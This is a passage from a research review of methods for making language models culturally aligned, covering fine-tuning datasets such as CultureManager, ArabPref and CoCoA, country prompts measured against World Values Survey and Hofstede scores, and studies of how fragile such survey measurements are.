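CultureManager had the highest average score for every culture except Spanish, where a model fine-tuned directly on the tasks scored highest, at 55.1. It was best on seven of the ten tasks, but some of its leads are too small to be meaningful. On Chinese gender bias, for example, it beat pooled CultureLLM by 0.1 points, while its own score had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs.

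The case for task-specific data is fairly strong, because CultureManager beat the survey-trained models in all five cultures with about the same number of examples. It is less clear whether cultural knowledge caused the improvement, because the model also learns the task itself from the examples, including what spam looks like and which label to write. In Chinese, the largest gain over the original model was in spam detection, from 43.3 to 63.5, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that spam is less tied to culture than the other tasks.

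The evidence for interference is mixed. Pooling data from all the cultures made CultureLLM worse in Spanish and Turkish but better in the other three. Pooling CultureManager's data lowered its scores considerably, but each task came from only one culture, so pooling also mixed tasks and languages, and either could have caused the drop. Having only one culture per task also made it easy to choose the right adapter. The base model did so more than 95% of the time on most tasks, but it could often have relied on the language of the text alone, which wouldn't help it distinguish Mexicans from Spaniards.

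The benefit may also shrink in stronger models. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, CultureManager raised the Arabic average only from 65.1 to 67.6, although it still raised the Bengali average from 33.0 to 50.7.

No human checked the synthetic examples. One of them marks as true the claim that German workplaces strictly follow rules and regulations. A model trained on many such sentences may learn stereotypes along with facts.

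### Preferences that differ by country

All the methods so far train mainly on examples of what to write. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) instead paired preferred behaviours with discouraged ones for each of the 22 Arab League countries. Their dataset, ArabPref, has 31,060 training pairs, half in English and half in Modern Standard Arabic, on topics such as dress, food and religion. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the pairs by paraphrasing material from CultureBank, travel blogs and embassies' travel advice.

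The data vary by country within a topic, so fine-tuning can teach a model to use the stated context. On alcohol, for example, the preferred answers describe strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya, restriction to certain venues in Jordan, and fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. A single "Arab" label would obscure these differences.

People familiar with each country reviewed the test data, and annotators rejected about 15% of the English candidates. The paper describes this review in detail only for the test data. If no one reviewed the training pairs this way, a similar share of them could be wrong, since they came from the same sources.

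The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each reply instead of pairs of replies. They often added CARE, an existing set of cultural preferences, to the training data. GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy. Supervised fine-tuning on both datasets raised the Arabic average of Jais, a model built for Arabic, from 3.54 to 4.43. The same training lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's Arabic average from 3.98 to 3.57, mostly because its literacy score fell sharply, while KTO raised the average to 4.47. No method was best for every model and language.

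The results are less favourable on a separate multiple-choice test. Its wrong answers include behaviours from other Arab countries, so it measures more directly whether a model can tell the countries apart.

| Model and language | Before training | After DPO on ArabPref and CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Jais-7B, English | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Jais-7B, Arabic | 39.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 63.3% | 68.6% |
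| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 57.6% | 58.7% |

DPO on the same data raised Jais's judged score in Arabic from 3.54 to 4.34, a large increase given that its accuracy rose by less than 4 points. Its scores for general quality and cultural appropriateness rose by almost the same amount. The training may therefore have taught the models more about writing good replies than about the differences between Arab countries such as Oman and Tunisia. Much larger commercial models with no special training scored 75–81% in English and 72–77% in Arabic.

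*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) presents 1,500 English examples based on UNESCO's classification of culture, with replies written by GPT-4.1 and judged helpful, harmless and honest by another model. When a user asks whether every family gathering should serve alcohol, the reply given as correct is that practices vary and one should respect people's preferences. This is sensible when no culture is named, but a Lebanese or Saudi host would learn little from it. The dataset can therefore reward general tact without testing whether a model adapts to a particular reader.

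Culturally fine-tuned models, including CultureLLM, reportedly improved a joint score for the three qualities by 4–6% and reduced cultural failures by 18%. However, coverage is very uneven. Two overlapping festival categories supply 771 of the 1,500 examples, while opera and musical instruments have one each.

### Predicting which data will work

Because fine-tuning is expensive and its results vary so much, developers would like to judge a dataset before training on it. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for measurable properties of datasets that predict successful fine-tuning. They measured vocabulary, repetition, similarity of meaning and clustering in 9 to 13 datasets each for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, then condensed the measures into three components per language. The first component mainly reflects similarity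 of meaning, the second mainly reflects variety of wording, and the third reflects something different in each language. They fine-tuned three models on each dataset and compared the components with the models' scores on cultural tests.

No component predicted success across languages, models and tests. Some correlations were strong, such as 0.85 between the first component and one Arabic knowledge test for Llama. But the researchers computed more than 200 correlations, each from about a dozen datasets, and some would look strong by chance.

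Masoud and colleagues also tested the components more directly. From five datasets per language, they took the examples that ranked highest or lowest on a component and compared each selection with a random one of the same size. With three models, this gave 15 comparisons for each selection. For Japanese, examples with high values on the first component beat random selection eight times and lost once, while those with low values won twice and lost three times. For Arabic, they call the third component the most reliable signal, but high values won nine times and lost twice, and low values won eight times and lost three times. If both extremes beat random selection, a developer can't use the component to decide which examples to prefer. For now, developers have to train a model to find out whether a dataset works.

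### Training a model when not to adapt

*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions that specify a culture together with questions that don't. For example, a Korean drink is a suitable answer to a question about Korean drinks, but a question about drinks in general gives no reason to prefer one.

Their method uses sentences with a blank at the end. The grounded context g might be "A representative Korean dessert drink ___", and the neutral context n "Alone at home, drinking ___". The model scores the same two entities in both, a local one such as *sikhye* (a sweet rice drink) and one from another culture such as espresso. The score of entity e in context k is

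s(e | k) = log p(e | k) − α log p₀(e)

where p₀(e) is the probability that the original model gives the entity with no context at all. Subtracting it corrects for the fact that some words are common everywhere. The weight α is 1 for grounded contexts and 0.3 for neutral ones in training, and 1 for both in testing. The gap Δ(k) is the local entity's score minus the other entity's score.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The contrastive loss applies to the grounded context:

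L_g = −log σ(Δ(g))

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If espresso leads by 2, so that Δ(g) = −2, the loss is about 2.13. If sikhye leads by 5, it is below 0.01. Training therefore pushes the local entity ahead when the sentence calls for it.

The neutral calibration loss, L_n = (Δ(n)/10)², is zero when the two entities score equally in the neutral context. The drift penalty, L_d = ((Δ(n) − Δ₀(n))/10)², is zero when the neutral gap equals the original model's, Δ₀(n). The default weights are 1 for the contrastive loss, 2 for calibration and 1 for drift. With these weights, the sum of the calibration and drift terms is smallest when the neutral gap is one third of its original value, so an original gap of −3 has a target of −1. Because both contexts use the same pair, the model can't keep all three losses low by making sikhye more likely everywhere.

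The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) measures the result. It compares every local entity with every entity from the other culture and gives the percentage of pairs in which the other culture's entity scores higher:

CBS = 100 × (pairs in which the other-culture entity scores higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose two local drinks score −2 and −5, and two Western drinks score −3 and −6. The Western drink scores higher in one of the four local-Western pairs (−3 against −5), so the CBS is 25. The target is 0 in grounded contexts and 50 in neutral ones. The CBS ignores the size of the gap, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

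Across four models and ten languages, CoCoA reduced the average grounded CBS from 43 to 24, and the average neutral CBS was 50.2. The test entities and sentences were not in the training data. The following averages for Llama-3.1-8B show what each part contributed.

| Version | Grounded CBS (target 0) | Neutral CBS (target 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| Prompt: persona from the culture | 36.2 | 40.5 |
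| Prompt: persona, plus comparison with the West | 36.9 | 42.1 |
| CoCoA without the contrastive loss | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| CoCoA without neutral calibration | 13.4 | 37.0 |
| CoCoA without the drift penalty | 15.2 | 58.8 |
| Full CoCoA | 15.2 | 50.3 |
| Full CoCoA without gradient reconciliation | 15.3 | 49.9 |

Gradient reconciliation was meant to stop the grounded and neutral losses from pulling the weights in opposite directions. When the two updates conflict, it removes part of the conflicting component from each. The abstract presents this step as part of the method, but simply adding the updates worked just as well.

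The neutral CBS averaged 50.2, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. Llama's neutral CBS was 36.0 in Vietnamese, for example, and Mistral's was 58.6 in Korean. Seven of the 40 model-language combinations needed their own loss weights. With the default weights, Llama's neutral CBS in Korean was 69.1.

Neither prompt improved the grounded score on Llama or Qwen3-8B, but the comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage. The Llama model had no instruction training, so it had little training in following such prompts. One prompt tells the model to think about cultural differences before it responds, but the test scores the missing words immediately, so the model can't reason first. The neutral test is also unfair to persona prompts, because the context is no longer neutral once a prompt says "You are a person with Korean cultural background", and a preference for sikhye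 is then reasonable.

Lee and colleagues also found that the grounded gap widened mainly because the other culture's entity became less likely. Its log-probability fell by 6.87 on average, a roughly thousandfold drop in probability, while that of the local entity rose by only 0.21. For a question about Korean drinks, the model mostly learned that espresso is a wrong answer and hardly became more likely to name sikhye. This is enough for it to rank sikhye above espresso, but in open-ended writing it could still name another drink that isn't Korean. The researchers tested only blanks with an obvious cue or none, and always compared local entities with Western ones.

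CoCoA also provides some evidence on interference. A single adapter trained on all ten languages reached a grounded CBS of 17.2, close to the 15.2 of separate adapters, although its neutral score drifted to 56.2. CoCoA used the same task in every language, unlike CultureManager's tests, and pooling the languages hurt performance much less.

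## Naming a culture in the prompt: effects on expressed values

Cultural prompting can be as simple as adding the sentence "You are a citizen of Jordan". The better the model's default answers already fit the named country, the less this can improve them.

### Which country a model picks when nobody names one

One way to expose the default is to make a model choose a place. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions in 24 languages. The questions covered topics such as which values shape family life, and the prompt told the model to pick the place itself. A second model then extracted the countries from the answers.

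The models picked a country where the language of the question is official between 43% (Command-R) and 78% (GPT-4o mini) of the time. Among foreign countries, five models named Japan most often, and Gemini named Japan and the United States equally often. GPT-4o mini and Command-R named the United States more often than Japan. In English, 27% of the answers mentioned Japan, nearly as many as mentioned any English-speaking country (31%).

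The counting method exaggerates Japan's lead over the United States because it excludes mentions of each language's own countries. English answers therefore add to Japan's total but not to that of the United States. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, the totals are much closer, with 10,368 mentions of Japan and 8,782 of the United States.

Tests that don't force a choice of place find a stronger American default. Khanuja and colleagues took replies to prompts that named no culture and compared them with 22 countries. They found that 33.1% of the replies were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. *Location Not Found* (2026) asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, and found a bias towards American answers even in languages other than English. In 17.5% of responses, the models gave the right local answer but added unrequested American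 information. Japan may simply be a popular example of "a culture", while the United States is more often the unstated norm.

The concentration on a few countries seems to grow mainly during supervised fine-tuning. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues measured it in English with normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model names all countries equally often and 0 if it always names the same one. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model available at each stage of training, entropy fell from 0.84 after pretraining to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, then barely changed (0.64). Seven of eight other models also had lower entropy in their final version than in their base version. The base models had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question, which could account for some of the difference. But *Location Not Found* reports a stronger American bias in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

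### Measuring the distance to a country

In the standard experiment on values, researchers ask a model each survey question once without a country and once with a country in the prompt. They convert both sets of answers into positions in a space of values, and measure how far each position is from that of the country's people. On the World Values Survey's map, the distance between model m and country c is

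d(m, c) = √[(x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²]

Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the answers, after subtracting the human average for each question and dividing by the standard deviation. The weights come from a statistical analysis of the human answers.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Who answers | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular (+) | Distance from the country |
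|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | −0.9 | −0.8 | |
| Model, no country named | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Model A, country named | −0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Model B, country named | −2.1 | −2.4 | 2.0 |

When the prompt names the country, both models express values closer to those of its people, but Model B overshoots and ends up more traditional than they are. Distance alone doesn't show the overshoot.

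*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form of the experiment. The journal version, published in PNAS Nexus in September 2024, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, using 107 countries and territories and ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness and respect for authority. The default prompt began "You are an average human being", and the cultural prompt added that this person was born and lives in a given country. The researchers averaged responses over ten prompt wordings for every model except GPT-3.

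When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of people in Finland (a distance of 0.20) and farthest from those of people in Jordan (4.10). Naming each country in turn reduced the average distance by about a third, from 2.42 to 1.57. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the average fell only from 3.35 to 2.83. GPT-4o's remaining gap is substantial, about the same as the distance between its default answers and those of people in Uruguay.

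### Better prompts

Tao and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on five open-weight models and also had a program search for better wordings. A language model proposes new instructions, the program tries them on the model under test, and it keeps the wording θ with the smallest average distance over a set of training countries:

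θ* = arg min (1/N) Σ d(m, c; θ), summed over the N training countries c

The program searched for wordings using 80% of the countries, and the researchers tested the result on the other 20%, rotating the groups so that every country was used for testing. The table gives average distances for the simple prompt "You are a citizen of X" and for the best search method, MIPROv2 with a large model proposing the wordings.

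| Model | No country | Simple prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The simple prompt helped all five models, which is good evidence that Tao and colleagues' result wasn't specific to OpenAI's models of the time. The optimised prompt did better still for four of them, but the gains depended on which model proposed the wordings. When a small model proposed them, Gemma's average distance was 2.18, worse than with the simple prompt. The search also minimised the same distance that the test measures, so its success may not extend beyond questionnaires.

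The role that the prompt gives the model also affects its answers. *You are Turkish*, *I am Turkish* and *How would Turks answer?* all name the same country, but the first asks for role-play, the second for adaptation to a user and the third for a forecast. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared these three kinds of prompt on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. For three of the four models, forecasting moved answers most reliably towards those of the country's people. Models therefore seem to have learned more about national opinion than they express in a role or when talking to a user. Forecasting is the obvious choice for survey researchers, but it is less useful to chatbot operators, whose users want advice rather than a prediction of what their compatriots think.

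### Country, language and personal names

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compare naming a country in the prompt with writing the prompt in that country's language. They put 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. First-language speakers corrected the translations, and the dataset has 332,640 responses.

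Naming a country's perspective in the prompt and changing the prompt's language both affected the models' answers, but naming the perspective brought them closer to those of the country's people. Doing both worked no better than naming the perspective in English, so an operator who has already named the country in an English system prompt has no reason to translate it for the sake of values. Even with a perspective named, the models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found this pattern in all ten models, wherever their developers were based.

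*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports the same for advice. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or a local language, with or without a sentence like "I am from India". Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

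When the prompt already named the country, switching from English to the local language changed the average rating by at most 0.14 points. Claude's advice became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's change was too small to distinguish from chance. Naming the country had a larger effect in all three models, although that effect was measured only against advice to Americans.

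Jeripity Venkata's main result is that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than people's own survey answers. This is weaker evidence about cultural prompting because more than a third of the replies came from prompts that named no country. The figure also subtracts a survey score, such as a country's attitude to divorce, from a rating of advice about an arranged marriage, and a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on the other.

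Personal names are a weaker cue than countries. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested eight models on eight countries using the World Values Survey's map. Naming a country explicitly often reduced the distance on the map between a model's answers and that country's, but the effect varied widely across models and countries. Names influenced the answers less reliably, and a model's response to them was unrelated to its response to explicit prompts. Results from explicit prompts therefore can't be used to predict how a model will respond when a user only signs a message "Yuki". The thesis also found that when the distance shrank, the answers hadn't always moved in the right direction.

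### Overshooting

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used Hofstede's six dimensions instead of the map and found that naming a country shifted models' scores a lot, but by the wrong amount. They gave eight models Hofstede's 24-question survey 50 times per prompt, at the setting that makes answers vary most. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the absolute gaps on the six dimensions. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States among the six countries tested.

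| Country named | Total distance over eight models, no country named | Total distance, country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,028 | 892 | −13% |
| India | 1,276 | 991 | −22% |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,169 | +4% |
| Japan | 1,675 | 1,355 | −19% |
| China | 1,677 | 1,388 | −17% |
| France | 1,310 | 1,489 | +14% |

The total distance across the six countries fell for seven of the eight models but rose by 38% for Llama 3.1. Across all models and countries, the distance fell by only 10%, leaving an average gap of 25 points per dimension on Hofstede's 0–100 scale.

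Large shifts in a model's answers don't guarantee a closer match to the named culture. When the prompt described an average person from Japan, GPT-5's individualism score dropped from 78 to −4 and its power distance score rose from 14 to 84, but its total distance from Japan barely changed, from 255 to 253. Luther and Brown conclude that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 moved too far.

In the French case, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. The scoring method may partly explain this result. Hofstede's formulas include an adjustable constant for each dimension, and Luther and Brown set it so that the midpoint between the highest and lowest of their 56 scores was 50. The two most extreme scores on each dimension therefore determine where every model falls relative to real countries. On indulgence, the extremes were Llama 3.1 answering as a French person (113) and DeepSeek-V3.1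 answering as an Iranian (−13). With other models in the study, the match to France might have been better or worse. Shifts between prompts, such as GPT-5's drop of 83 points, don't depend on the constants.

### When a model doesn't really answer the survey

A model can also look close to a population without responding to the questions. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six fairly small open models a Norwegian questionnaire on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the models with 1,282 Norwegians, using the squared distance

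d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x holds the model's five scores, μ holds the Norwegian averages and Σ describes how Norwegians' scores vary together. A gap counts for less in a direction in which Norwegians themselves differ a lot.

Three of the models, including two specialised in Norwegian, failed questions designed to catch inattentive respondents. Their averages looked human only because their answers varied little. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, gave nearly the same number for every question. Prompts describing people with opposite moral priorities moved its scores by less than a point in total, compared with 20 to 33 points for the models that passed. Similarly, in the CoCoA tests, persona prompts hardly affected a Llama model without instruction training.

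For the three models that passed, the researchers then added the persona of an adult Norwegian from a Nordic welfare society, with a moderate moral outlook typical of the population. The persona contained no survey results, but d² fell by 44% for Gemma 4, 62% for Qwen3-14B and 77% for Qwen3-8B. Since d² is a squared distance, the distance itself fell by 25%, 38% and 52%.

These are sizeable improvements, but knowledge of Norway may not be the cause. Without the persona, Gemma and Qwen3-14B put more weight on care and fairness than Norwegians do, and the word "moderate" alone could have pulled their answers towards the middle. A moderate persona from another country would have tested this. The measurement is also fragile, since reversing the order of the answer scale changed Gemma's d² from 5.42 to 2.80, a larger difference than the persona made.

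### Personas and missing knowledge

Like a training marker, a prompt can bring out only what a model has already learned. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues wrote 296 questions on the customs and proverbs of the Igbo of southern Nigeria and checked them with native speakers. Eight models answered the questions in multiple-choice form, either with no persona or with one of ten personas, such as a professor or a married woman from the state of Imo or Ebonyi.

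The effect varied by model. Personas raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.4 points on average and changed GPT-OSS 120B's by 0.3. They lowered the accuracy of AfriqueQwen, which specialises in African languages, by five to six points. Llama gained at least 8 points under every persona, so the improvement probably came from a longer prompt that made it answer more carefully, rather than from any particular identity. Switching between the two states made almost no difference, but the right option was the same for both, so regional knowledge couldn't improve the score.

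The models did much worse when they had to explain the customs in their own words. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, scored 97% and 26%. Uzor and colleagues conclude that a persona can't supply missing cultural knowledge. This is plausible, but they tested personas only on the multiple-choice questions, where several models already did well. Adding personas to the open questions would test the conclusion directly. The explanations were also rated by only one person.

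### Who benefits

Naming a country helps most when its people's values are far from the model's default. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, naming Jordan cut GPT-4o's distance from that country's values from 4.10 to 0.36. With the optimised prompts that Eren and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States. The program that optimised the prompts may have used one or both of these countries in its search, but that would not explain such a large difference.

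Naming a country can make a model's answers less representative of that country when its default answers are already close. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. That increase is too large to explain by the lack of room to improve, and it means the prompt replaced a nearly perfect match with an inaccurate picture of Finns. The match worsened similarly for Switzerland and Luxembourg. A poor starting match doesn't guarantee a gain, since the distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. Overall, GPT-4o moved closer to 71% of the countries and territories. Before adding a country to a system prompt, an operator should check that it helps for that country and that model.

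Stereotypes probably cause some failures. Jeripity Venkata finds that Japan was the only country for which the models' advice was more collectivist than people's survey answers, by 0.43 points, and suggests that the models had learned an outdated, traditional image of Japan. The size of this gap, like the overall average, depends on a doubtful match between scales, but GPT-5's exaggerated Japanese answers on Hofstede's survey also suggest stereotyping.

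The effect also depends on the topic. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, the gains were mostly on religion, gender roles and material values connected with work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. A country prompt may therefore improve answers about religion without bringing answers about the courts or parliament closer to local opinion.

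All these results concern national averages. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used the European Social Survey to examine whether models can also represent individuals. The study concludes that models rely on a single assumption about a country rather than detailed knowledge of it. With detailed knowledge, each further fact about a respondent should make the answers more accurate, whereas a single assumption should bring one large improvement when the country is named and very little after that. Since most variation in values lies within countries, a prompt that brings the answers closer to Jordan's average can still take them further from a particular Jordanian reader's beliefs.

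## Whether survey scores show real adaptation

A model's distance from a country on the World Values Survey's map depends on which answer options it picks, and that choice can depend on how the question is laid out. If the layout affects the model's answers more than the country named in the prompt does, a shorter distance from Jordan is weak evidence of adaptation.

Layout and habit affect people's answers too, but apparently much less. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Many questionnaires contain statements both for and against the same trait. People who agree with one set tend to disagree with the other, so the two scores correlate at −0.69 to −0.82. In the models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, because models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite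 too. Such response habits explained 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% of that in people's.

### Changing the format but not the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey studies of culture:

- stability: trivial changes in format don't alter the result
- extrapolability: agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others
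- steerability: a prompt can make a model answer like the people of a given culture

One study tested the stability of answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. It gave each model 180 opinion questions and either reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of people's answers in 15 countries.

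A less direct test used cover letters. GPT-4o rewrote them in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then rated the letters under different conditions.

| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each letter separately or comparing the two | 0.03 (power distance) | 0.17 (indulgence) |
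| Scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.03 (masculinity) | 0.09 (indulgence) |
| Role: hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.06 (indulgence) | 0.37 (long-term orientation) |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.02 (power distance) | 0.77 (long-term orientation) |

Khan and colleagues treat all four changes as irrelevant to the values being tested. This is convincing for the number of points on the scale, which had the smallest effects, but less so for the roles, since an applicant and an employer could reasonably prefer different letters. Nobody collected human ratings of the letters, so we can't tell whether people would have been more consistent.

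The extrapolation test is weak evidence of a problem specific to models. The researchers grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six Hofstede dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions gave the same groups. One or two dimensions did little better than chance for both human and model scores. A good match on individualism is therefore not enough to infer a match on the other five dimensions, whether the answers come from people or models.

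To test steerability, researchers told the models to imagine being a person from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the answers of people in those countries as the countries' answers were from one another. A program that used half the questions to search for better prompts reduced the ratio to 1.94, so by this measure a nation's opinions were still closer, on average, to those of a random foreign country than to a model's answers.

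The ratio probably exaggerates the failure. National results average many people's answers, which pulls them towards the middle of the scale and towards one another, while a model has to pick a single option. The first prompt also told the model to convince readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answer, which encourages caricature. The ratio also doesn't compare these answers with those given when no country was named, so it can't show whether naming one helped.

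Khan and colleagues' last experiment shows how one design choice can reverse a conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences on a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. That doesn't prove the model has no preference, because people also use a neutral option to avoid an awkward question. But a ranking of nations that disappears when "no preference" is available is a poor basis for claims about deep-seated bias. Khan and colleagues say that their work doesn't show cultural evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid".

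### Comparing noise with differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the problem for the ten questions that Tao and colleagues used. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 wordings of the instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%).

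Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B's answers by up to 2.4 units on the cultural map, but moved Qwen2.5-3B's by at most 0.11. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's default answers were about 2.4 units from the average country. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable for 25 of 29 alternative wordings.

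A question with a ratio above 1 can still be useful, because the ratio describes a single answer to a single wording, and an average over 30 wordings is much steadier. The ratio can also be high just because the models share a view, since its denominator measures how much they differ from one another. No prompt in the study named a country, so the study measures the models' default views and gives only indirect evidence about whether they adapt.

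### Eight ways to describe the same person

JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, takes some context and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. This removes some common sources of noise, such as random sampling and answers that a program can't read. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) uses JEV to test how much the form of the request matters.

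They gave JEV Hofstede's 24 questions under 25 conditions: 12 Saudi personas, 12 American personas matched for age and gender, and no persona. They asked in English and Arabic, built the request in eight ways, and sent each version 30 times, which produced 288,000 answers.

To measure adaptation, let d be the difference between JEV's Saudi and American profiles on the six dimensions, and h the same difference in Hofstede's published scores. The share of the national difference that JEV reproduces is

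s = (d · h) / ‖h‖²

A share of 100% means JEV's answers moved the full distance in the expected direction. Taking differences also cancels the adjustable constants that made Luther and Brown's distances hard to interpret.

| How the request was built | Share in English | Share in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in a separate data field | 87% | 62% |
| Chat-style prompt ("Imagine you are …") | 104% | 70% |
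| Chat-style, without the instruction on answer format | 101% | 65% |
| Chat-style, options as ordered levels | 107% | 69% |
| Chat-style, levels in reverse order | 100% | 72% |
| Description of a respondent in the third person | 89% | 42% |
| Chat-style, all 24 questions in one request | 104% | 70% |
| Chat-style, instructions in the other language | 97% | 72% |

Changing only the set-up therefore moved the result by 20 points in English and 30 in Arabic. A researcher who tried only the third-person description would conclude that JEV reproduces less than half the difference in Arabic, while most other set-ups gave about two thirds or more. The 30 repetitions would not reveal this, because JEV's answers hardly varied between them.

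In all eight set-ups, however, changing the persona from American to Saudi moved the answers in the expected overall direction, and the share was always smaller in Arabic. Mixing the languages showed that Arabic questions lowered the share by about 30 points and Arabic instructions by only about 4. The study used only one translation, so it is unclear whether the cause is Arabic in general or this particular wording.

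A high share can also hide errors in other directions. In the first English set-up, JEV fell only 13% short along the expected direction but was off by 61% of the length of h at right angles to it. The total error was √(0.13² + 0.61²), or about 62%. Much of it came from long-term orientation, where JEV put Saudis below Americans in every set-up, while Hofstede's scores put them above. Hofstede's scores come from different periods and unmatched samples, so they are better evidence of the direction of a difference than of its exact size.

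### From questionnaires to concrete situations

Even a stable questionnaire score would matter little to a chatbot's users if it didn't predict the advice they get. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang et al., 2026) tested whether questionnaires predict people's priorities in concrete situations. For its dataset, Re³Culture, more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction. They then chose realistic dilemmas they considered important in their culture, ranked the values that should decide each one, and wrote a response.

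When two values conflicted in a dilemma, a participant's questionnaire answers predicted which one they ranked higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also reversed between topics. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.20 to 0.15), but self-direction was far ahead in questions about personal life choices (0.36 to 0.12).

Although this result is about people, it makes matching questionnaire answers a doubtful goal for models. The result has two limits. First, a language model translated participants' own lists of values into the ten standard ones, and any mistakes would push the accuracy towards 50%. Second, the test concerns individuals, so a country's average could still predict the average priorities of its people, because individual quirks cancel out.

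Didenko and colleagues cite similarly weak links for models. In one study, the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04. Other studies found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 with ratings of actions, and below 0.3 with choices in a donation task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested models on 15,000 multiple-choice items based on advice requests from Reddit. The models reliably matched values to actions, but became less consistent when they had to act out a value as a persona, a task close to cultural prompting.

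*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that many behavioural tests use items that nobody has independently shown to measure the value in question, or tasks that still look like questionnaires. A low correlation between survey and behavioural scores could therefore come from flaws in either test. Until a study links survey scores to ordinary conversations, the scores are best read as evidence about how a model answers surveys.

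### What it means to match a population

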